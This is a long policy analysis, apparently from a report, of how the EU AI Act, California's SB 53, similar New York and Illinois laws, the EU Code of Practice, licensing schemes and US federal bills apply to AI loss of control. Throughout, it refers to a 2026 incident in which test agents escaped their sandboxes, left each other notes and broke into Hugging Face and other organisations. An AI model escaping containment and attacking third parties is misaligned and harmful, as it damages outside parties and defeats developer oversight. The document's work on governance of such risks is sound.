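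Anthropic found similar failures in its own tests. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that the company suspended its cybersecurity tests, reviewed 141,006 past runs and found six problematic runs across three incidents, the earliest in April. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

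### Does the Act cover the July events?

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," in remarks reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the Act's drafters never considered agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

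The Commission's side has offered at least three answers. In September 2026 the Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In October an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in December that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

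The comparison with a virus has little support in the text of the Act. Placing on the market and putting into service both require someone to supply the system or model, and nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face. Even if the agents ended up in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt, losing an exemption does not bring a company within the Act. The Commission would still need one of the triggers, and the only one that seems to fit is output used in the Union. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the intrusion affected customers in the EU, but it would be odd to say that customers who were hacked "used" the agents' output.

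This reading would also do little to prevent the next escape. If the Act applied only after a model had escaped, it would not require the developer to build a better sandbox beforehand. Fear of a fine might make a company more careful, but the Commission could not require a containment plan or check one.

Internal use is a better basis for bringing the research model within the Act, though it depends on facts that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI's staff were already using the model for research, so the company may have put a system built on it into service before the July tests. The Commission would have to show that some of this use took place in the EU. It would also have to show that the sentence in Recital 97 about purely internal processes does not apply, although that sentence seems to describe a model that a few researchers use for experiments. It could argue that the model was helping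 to develop OpenAI's products, or that breaking into other people's private data affects their rights. Each argument is arguable, but a court would have to accept several such steps.

The argument that the AI Act applies is much simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model reaches the market, so the exemption no longer covered Sol if OpenAI had placed it on the EU market before the July tests. A commercial product also could not easily qualify as existing only for scientific research. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the Code of Practice applies this duty throughout the model's life, including development. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks.

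OpenAI could object that the version under test was not the product, because it ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. But the duty attaches to the model, and those safeguards are largely part of the system around it. A risk assessment of Sol would have to consider what might happen when engineers removed the safeguards and gave it hacking tasks. That would depend on whether the sandbox could contain the model, and by 7 July OpenAI had evidence from May, June and early July that it could not.

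The objection that Sol did only a small part of the damage is harder to answer. The Commission could reply that the same weak containment held both models, so a proper assessment for Sol would have exposed the problem for both. That is a sound argument about what OpenAI should have done, but it would not make OpenAI answerable under the Act for everything the research model did. A court might also treat a failure that mostly concerned another model as a minor breach.

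The Act's text as a whole supports a narrow version of the Commission's case. The Act very probably covers the risks of testing a model that is already for sale in the EU. It may also cover a model that a company uses only internally, if that use takes place in the EU and matters to the company's products. It does not treat a model's escape as a release. Scannell is therefore right about most unreleased models under test, but too sweeping about testing in general.

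This leaves a serious gap in the Act's coverage of loss of control. If OpenAI had tested only the research model that July, the intrusion would have been nearly as serious, but the Commission would have had a much weaker case. A developer that keeps its most capable model in-house may have fewer duties under the Act than one that sells a weaker model to the public. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" around escaped agents. That is a reasonable demand of lawmakers, but it doesn't identify which words in the Act a judge could rely on. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, said it would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

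The Commission could settle part of this by explaining when internal use counts as placing a model on the market and what "in the Union" means for a model running on servers abroad. It is preparing guidance on the Act, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records requests for clarity on both research exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development. Guidance would not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which would ultimately decide how much legal weight to give Recital 97. The Court might also have to decide whether the AI Office can penalise conduct in July, before it gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

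## Published safety frameworks and disclosure duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers internal use of AI models, which the EU AI Act leaves to interpretation. The California law took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model gets out of control inside the company. New York and Illinois have passed close copies, and the EU's Code of Practice contains similar commitments. Loss of control, previously a researchers' term, became a legal term in about a year.

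### How California defines the danger

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone above it is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

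The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The developer's work with the model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

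- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer can create the risk by developing, storing or using a model as well as by releasing it, so the risk can come from a model that no customer has seen. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

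SB 53 uses "loss of control" in its legislative findings and in its definition of a critical safety incident, but never defines it. Its closest wording is "evading the control", which suggests that the model acts to escape. That describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 well enough, but it is a poorer description of a system whose operators have lost the means to switch it off. A court might have to decide whether the words cover both.

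California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe is close to the upper limit of "deviation", the lowest grade on Stix and colleagues' scale, so it falls roughly where the next grade, bounded loss of control, begins. But the state's definition covers risk as well as damage already done, so a developer cannot dismiss an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face just because the losses were small.

The statute's "single incident" wording excludes gradual disempowerment, in which no single event causes the damage. The statute also doesn't cover a hiring screener that marks down women, however many applicants it affects.

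### What a developer must publish, follow and hand over

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and who inside the company makes sure that all this happens. Two other topics deal with the period before release: how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

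Under SB 53, the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. The duty to comply makes SB 53 more than a paperwork requirement, because a company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law.

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may include all this in the system card, a technical document that companies often publish alongside a model. The duty applies only when a developer releases a model to a third party for use, so it doesn't cover models that stay in-house or that outsiders receive mainly to test.

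Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The reporting duty may be the statute's most valuable provision for loss of control, because it gives a public authority regular information about models that nobody outside the company can examine.

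But the information may come too late or leave out the important part. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after some of them had reached the internet. A company reporting every three months could have sent one summary before the agents got online and the next after the break-in. The duty is also only to summarise assessments, so an engineer's discovery that agents were leaving each other notes need not appear unless someone at the company had already recognised it as evidence of a catastrophic risk.

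### Whistleblowers and penalties

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If that is right, the rules on whistleblowers matter as much as the framework does.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company has broken the statute, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee sues and shows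 that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed stray agents. A team member whose job included assessing such risks could have gone to the attorney general with legal protection if the company seemed to be breaking its framework. Otherwise, that person would have needed grounds to believe that the agents posed a specific and substantial danger to the public, which few people would have concluded in May. An engineer who only maintained the service the agents were using might not have been a covered employee, and would then have had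 to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The internal channel seems more promising, because the leaders who handled July's security incident did not know what the May observations meant, but a quarterly report to directors would have been a slow way to tell them.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so an attorney general could argue that each broken promise is a separate violation. The penalty clause does not cover frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although they too must publish basic transparency reports and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

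In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. SB 53 gives an attorney general two ways to make accusations of this kind, both of which depend on what the company had chosen to promise. The attorney general can allege that a developer did not do what its framework promised, or that it made a materially false or misleading statement about how it managed the risk. The second has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

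### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law almost word for word in places, including the definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states.

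| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | As in New York, in less clear wording |
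| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

New York's version has two advantages. It requires developers to explain "in detail" how they handle a risk, which leaves less room for generalities than asking them to describe their approach. The New York office can also consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as what companies disclose after an incident, without waiting for the legislature. Its weakness is the lack of whistleblower protection, because an office cannot easily check a framework if the people who know about breaches are afraid to speak.

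Only Illinois requires independent audits. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal whistleblower channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with improving on California's rules by requiring one. If anything, California's whistleblower protection looks stronger. The whistleblower section in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lacks California's rule that a company must prove it had innocent reasons for acting against an employee, and leaves employees to rely on the state's general whistleblower law for such remedies.

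Other states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. The federal government, however, has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### The EU Code of Practice

A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A signatory must therefore assess loss of control even if it does not expect 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

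The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's assessment process, which is a loop. The signatory identifies the risks from its model and writes scenarios showing how each could come about. It analyses the risks by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with acceptance criteria it has set for itself. If the risk is too high, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the loop at least once before placing the model on the market, and run lighter tests at chosen points throughout the model's life.

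For loss of control, the scenario might be an agent that obtains credentials during a test and uses them to reach outside computers. Engineers would test whether the model can do this and whether it tends to try, then estimate the chance that monitoring would miss it. If that chance exceeded the company's limit, they would have to tighten the sandbox or the model's permissions and repeat the analysis.

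The signatory must write all this down in two main documents. The Framework covers the company's general method, including tiers of risk, the safeguards that each tier requires, and who is responsible for them. In it, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which could give a regulator some warning. The Model Report covers a particular model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the company must notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, of its Framework and send it the Model Report before the model goes on the market. The company publishes shortened versions of these documents only "as necessary".

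Under California's SB 53, the public can read a developer's framework, apart from redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons, but the company does not have to send the state an unredacted copy. Publication lets outside researchers compare companies, while confidential submission lets a regulator see details of a sandbox that would help an attacker if they were public.

The Code affects how companies organise their work, although following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the AI Act. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), for example, uses the Code's four risks as its main categories and covers models that the company develops or uses as well as those it sells.

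The Code also helps with ordinary harms. Its transparency chapter commits model developers to giving technical documentation to companies that build products on their models. The vendor of a hiring screener could use this documentation to learn the model's known limits, and the AI Office can request it when a national authority needs to check a high-risk system. CSET adds that signatories must look beyond the four listed risks for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One employer's faulty screener would not qualify as a systemic risk, though discrimination on a large enough scale might.

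The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned about its limits on the day the Commission published it. They had written it for about 5 to 15 companies, but some estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also thought existing law gave AI whistleblowers too little protection, and proposed giving them a dedicated channel to the AI Office.

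### What stops a company from promising little

All these rules let the company write its own standard, and the state then holds the company to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this idea "trust but verify". The fullest defence of it is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026. It argues that governments face a dilemma over evidence, because acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and obliges them to disclose the evidence, from which the state can learn what to require later. Since finishing work on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives the internal-use summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has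 joined OpenAI. These moves are a reason to read the report as the view of people close to the system, though they are also the people who know how it works.

John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and reaches a similar conclusion. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His argument is strongest for technical control work, where a law that required a specific monitoring method could delay the adoption of a better one.

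Under SB 53, a developer that breaks a promise in its framework can face a penalty, which separates this approach from pure self-regulation. By contrast, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and several leading companies released in October 2026, as a voluntary path towards a self-regulation standard.

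The same duty also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that no agent in a hacking test will have any route to the internet, and that staff will stop the test within an hour of any alert. Another promises only "appropriate containment and timely review". If agents escape from both in the same way, the first company has plainly broken its framework and would be punished, even though its promise was more useful. The second can argue for years about what was appropriate.

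SB 53 requires a framework to cover all ten topics, but it sets no minimum level of safety for any of them and does not let the Office of Emergency Services reject a weak framework. A company could cover its use of outside assessors with one truthful sentence saying that it rarely uses them. Much of the pressure to do more has to come from concern for reputation, since customers, journalists and the company's own engineers can compare its framework with its competitors'. New York's requirement for detail should help if it is enforced.

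Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, giving up safety and liability provisions. Developers' freedom to promise little therefore came partly from a political bargain, not only from humility about what the state knew.

Weakening a framework is also fairly easy. A developer might promise to suspend any internal model that disables its own monitoring, then change "suspend" to "review" after a competitor pulls ahead. Under SB 53 it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the statute sets no test for a good justification, so "our competitors do not do this" would probably suffice. Because the 30 days seem to run from the change, the company could follow the weaker rule for weeks before anyone outside knew.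 It would remain liable for earlier breaches of the old version, but the same conduct would be lawful after the change.

The Code of Practice is stricter about changes to a Framework. A signatory must record how and why it changed its Framework, and must keep it at least "state-of-the-art". A company that dropped a safeguard that its competitors had shown to work would have trouble meeting that standard. But much of the evidence about the state of the art comes from the same few companies. If they all relaxed a safeguard in the same year, the AI Office would have to prove from research alone that the old practice was still the right one.

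### California's move towards state standards

The events of 2026 have persuaded California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that company-written standards are not enough. In September he issued an executive order that led to expert recommendations, published on 18 November. Under these recommendations, as reported in Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent parties would test and verify models during training and development as well as after release. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement.

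A baseline would address the problem of vague frameworks. If the state required an isolated network for every hacking test, a company could not avoid the duty by promising a weaker measure, or drop it because a competitor was making progress. The state would then have to know which forms of isolation work and keep that knowledge up to date. The frameworks could help with this, even if they have prevented little so far, because regulators could draw on several companies' published methods and on what went wrong with them. Singer and colleagues had proposed a similar sequence, calling SB 53 a first step and urging California to build up independent evaluation, get fuller information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

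California Governor Newsom wanted action on AI safety bills within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Lawmakers introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers in December, on the first day of the new legislative session (Newsweek, 2026, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*). Some people in the industry also want legal limits. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that in 2027 governments would need to define the safe frontier for AI development in law.

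Congress could halt state regulation of AI development before there is much evidence of how well it works. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The override would last three years from enactment. Newsweek notes that the bill could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements on testing and controlling development. Those requirements would apply while a model is still inside the company, when its developer has the best chance of containing it.

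## Licences and approval before release

California, New York and Illinois let a developer release a model without prior approval, as long as it publishes and follows a safety framework. Under a licensing scheme, the developer must wait for permission, which an authority can refuse. Governments already use such schemes, or weaker versions of them, for medical software, chatbots and other everyday products. In 2026 the US government also began to decide who could use some new frontier models, although no statute requires developers to seek its approval.

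### The parts of a licence

A licensing scheme specifies a trigger, the activity that a company needs permission to carry out. This is usually selling a product, but it could be training a model or running a dangerous test. The company describes the product and its purpose in an application and supplies evidence that the product is safe enough. The authority then grants the licence, refuses it, or grants it with conditions, such as limits on where a driverless car may operate.

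Products continue to change after they are approved. Reviewing every change will delay repairs as well as new features, but if the authority reviews none, the product in use will soon differ from the one it approved. Some licences expire, so the company must justify approval again with newer evidence, while others last until the authority withdraws them.

### Medical devices in the United States

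The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised medical software for decades. By mid-2025 its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them programs that analyse medical images.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the use its maker intends. Software that marks suspected bleeding on a brain scan is a medical device. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical use for it usually is not, even if thousands of people ask it about their headaches.

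The evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's risk. For the riskiest class, the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data. Nearly all AI devices take an easier route, known as 510(k) after a section of the statute, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker of the bleeding detector might show that its program finds as many bleeds on a set of stored scans as an earlier detector does, but it does not normally have to show that patients do better. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

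In 2022 Congress allowed makers to get FDA approval for later changes in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the maker lists the changes it expects, describes how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the maker of the bleeding detector expects to retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner, the plan would specify the scans, the retraining method and the accuracy the new version must reach on scans it has never processed. The maker can release the new version without another application if it reaches that accuracy, but the maker would have to apply again if it wanted the program to look for tumours as well.

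Authorisation does not catch every fault. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

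A recall often means a software correction, and the maker may have found the fault itself, so these figures do not mean that the FDA was wrong 60 times. But the number of early recalls suggests that testing on stored scans is a poor substitute for testing in a working hospital. If testing before release falls short for a program with one task and a known right answer, it is likely to fall much further short for an agent that can browse, write code and use other people's credentials.

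### China's registration of generative AI

China's scheme is nominally a registration, but a covered company cannot lawfully launch its service until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accepts the filing. The interim measures, in force since August 2023, apply to generative AI services that are offered to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. They exempt research and internal use if the company offers nothing to the public.

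A technical standard from February 2024, which later became a national standard, sets out what the company must test. Staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They then ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. The limit on refusals is sensible because a regulator that counted only bad answers would favour a model that refused every question.

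A provincial office reviews the filing before the national regulator does. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process, 238 of them that year. Apps that only call a registered model go through a lighter local procedure.

China has shown that a state can examine hundreds of AI services before launch, but its tests mainly measure what a model writes. The listed dangers range from subversion to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. An agent could answer all 1,000 test questions acceptably and still steal credentials to finish a task. A developer that used the agent only in-house would not have to register it.

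### The EU's conformity assessment

A vendor will have to carry out a conformity assessment before it sells a hiring screener in the EU. This is a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. For hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses, the vendor does the check itself. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters the system in an EU database.

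No authority has approved anything at this point. Only some biometric systems need to be examined by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body too.

Self-assessment can still help a rejected applicant. The vendor has to examine its data for bias and keep a file that an authority can demand later, so a vendor that never compared results for men and women would have difficulty justifying the omission. But if the vendor does the comparison badly, nobody is likely to correct it before the screener goes on sale.

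The Act requires a new assessment for a substantial modification. As in the FDA's scheme, a change needs no new assessment if the vendor planned and documented it at the time of the first one. The Act also covers changes made by others, so an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties.

None of this applies to hiring systems until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the duties mainly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would check their systems against. The delay will also have effects after those dates, because a system already on the market by then will generally come under the duties only if its design later changes significantly.

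| | US medical devices | China's generative AI services | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intended medical use | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Selling or first using a system for a listed purpose |
| Usual evidence | Equivalence to a device already on sale | Samples of training data and answers | A technical file covering the Act's requirements |
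| Who decides | The FDA | The internet regulator | Usually the vendor |
| Later changes | New application, unless an agreed plan covers the change | Updated filing | New assessment after a substantial modification, unless planned |
| Expiry | None fixed | None fixed | None for self-assessment; four or five years for a notified body's certificate |

### What the US government does before a release

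The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety programme, but Anthropic's Mythos model led it to change course on frontier AI. In April 2026, a preview of the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May, the leading companies were cooperating with a new White House testing effort, partly to avoid "more draconian steps", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports.

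The US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as a sharp change of policy. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this kind of testing, but it soon had to take its announcement down, and the executive order that President Trump signed in early June gave it no role. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the order instead assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.

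Under the order, a developer may work with the government to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government also helps choose those partners. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting system.

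Within days the government came much closer to refusing a licence. *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) reports that on 12 June it issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. The same day, OpenAI said that at the administration's request it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

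In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could have access to the latest models, a choice that developers had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). These statements can both be true, because a company that has seen its competitor's product go offline for two weeks has reason to treat a request as an order, even without a formal refusal. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) asked that same month whether the scheme was really voluntary.

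The government finished its framework for the reviews in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders do not know which models trigger a review, what result a model must achieve, or what happens when the developer changes the model. A company that disagrees with a review's outcome has no published procedure for challenging it.

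The practice also does little about loss of control inside a developer, because it focuses on what outsiders could do with a model that is good at hacking. On 26 June OpenAI and the administration were deciding which customers could have access to Sol. About two weeks later, agents in OpenAI's own tests, some running on Sol, broke into Hugging Face, which more careful vetting of customers would not have prevented.

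Six of the companies have since promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, a date they agreed with the White House. These pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### Three bills in Congress

Congress had considered a formal licence before Mythos. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill by senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme. The Department of Energy would run it, and a developer could not put an advanced system on the market until the system met the safety criteria, according to *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (Nextgov, 2025). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that included a duty of care for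 AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

By early December three other proposals had become the main contenders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

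| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Basis for stopping a release | The developer has no approval | Commerce Secretary finds the model unacceptably dangerous | Government power to block dangerous models |
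| Distinctive feature | A full licence for advanced models | Government standards, which can limit the pace of development | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. That is right in practice, since developers already wait for the government before releasing some models, but the bill would change the law considerably. The administration now relies on requests and export controls, and a developer can in principle decline a review. Under MONITOR, releasing a model without approval would itself be unlawful, and a developer with approval would have a clearer right to release it.

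The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would have overridden state laws on model development. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argued that Congress should not pass that draft as written, but said a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal authorities somewhat stronger powers. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version of the FRONTIER Act a "visibility bill at heart" because it concentrated on transparency, audits and incident reports, though it also included an emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version used California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and counted later substantial modifications towards it. The revised bill lets the government block a model but sets no binding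 federal standards, so a developer could find it hard to predict what would lead to a refusal.

The SAFE AI Act draft offers the most protection against loss of control. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much the developer puts into building them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

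*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers directly to models that "break out of test environments". The draft might still have missed the July intrusion, depending on how the final text defines internal deployment. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, and requiring more evaluations creates more occasions for an escape, often with the model's usual safeguards switched off. The evaluators would need the power to inspect the sandbox before the test began. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

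In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a weaker arrangement, in which federal evaluation would be mandatory but regulators would not decide whether a company could deploy its model (CSO Online, *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under a framework of this kind, if CAISI cannot block a release and a developer may go ahead once a deadline passes, the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time. If CAISI were understaffed, it could miss every deadline, and developers could legally release models it had not finished evaluating.

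When a developer needs a licence to release a model, delays in approval hurt the developer, which gives it a reason to want a well-staffed regulator. A slow regulator could also hold back a model that would have helped hospitals find flaws in their software.

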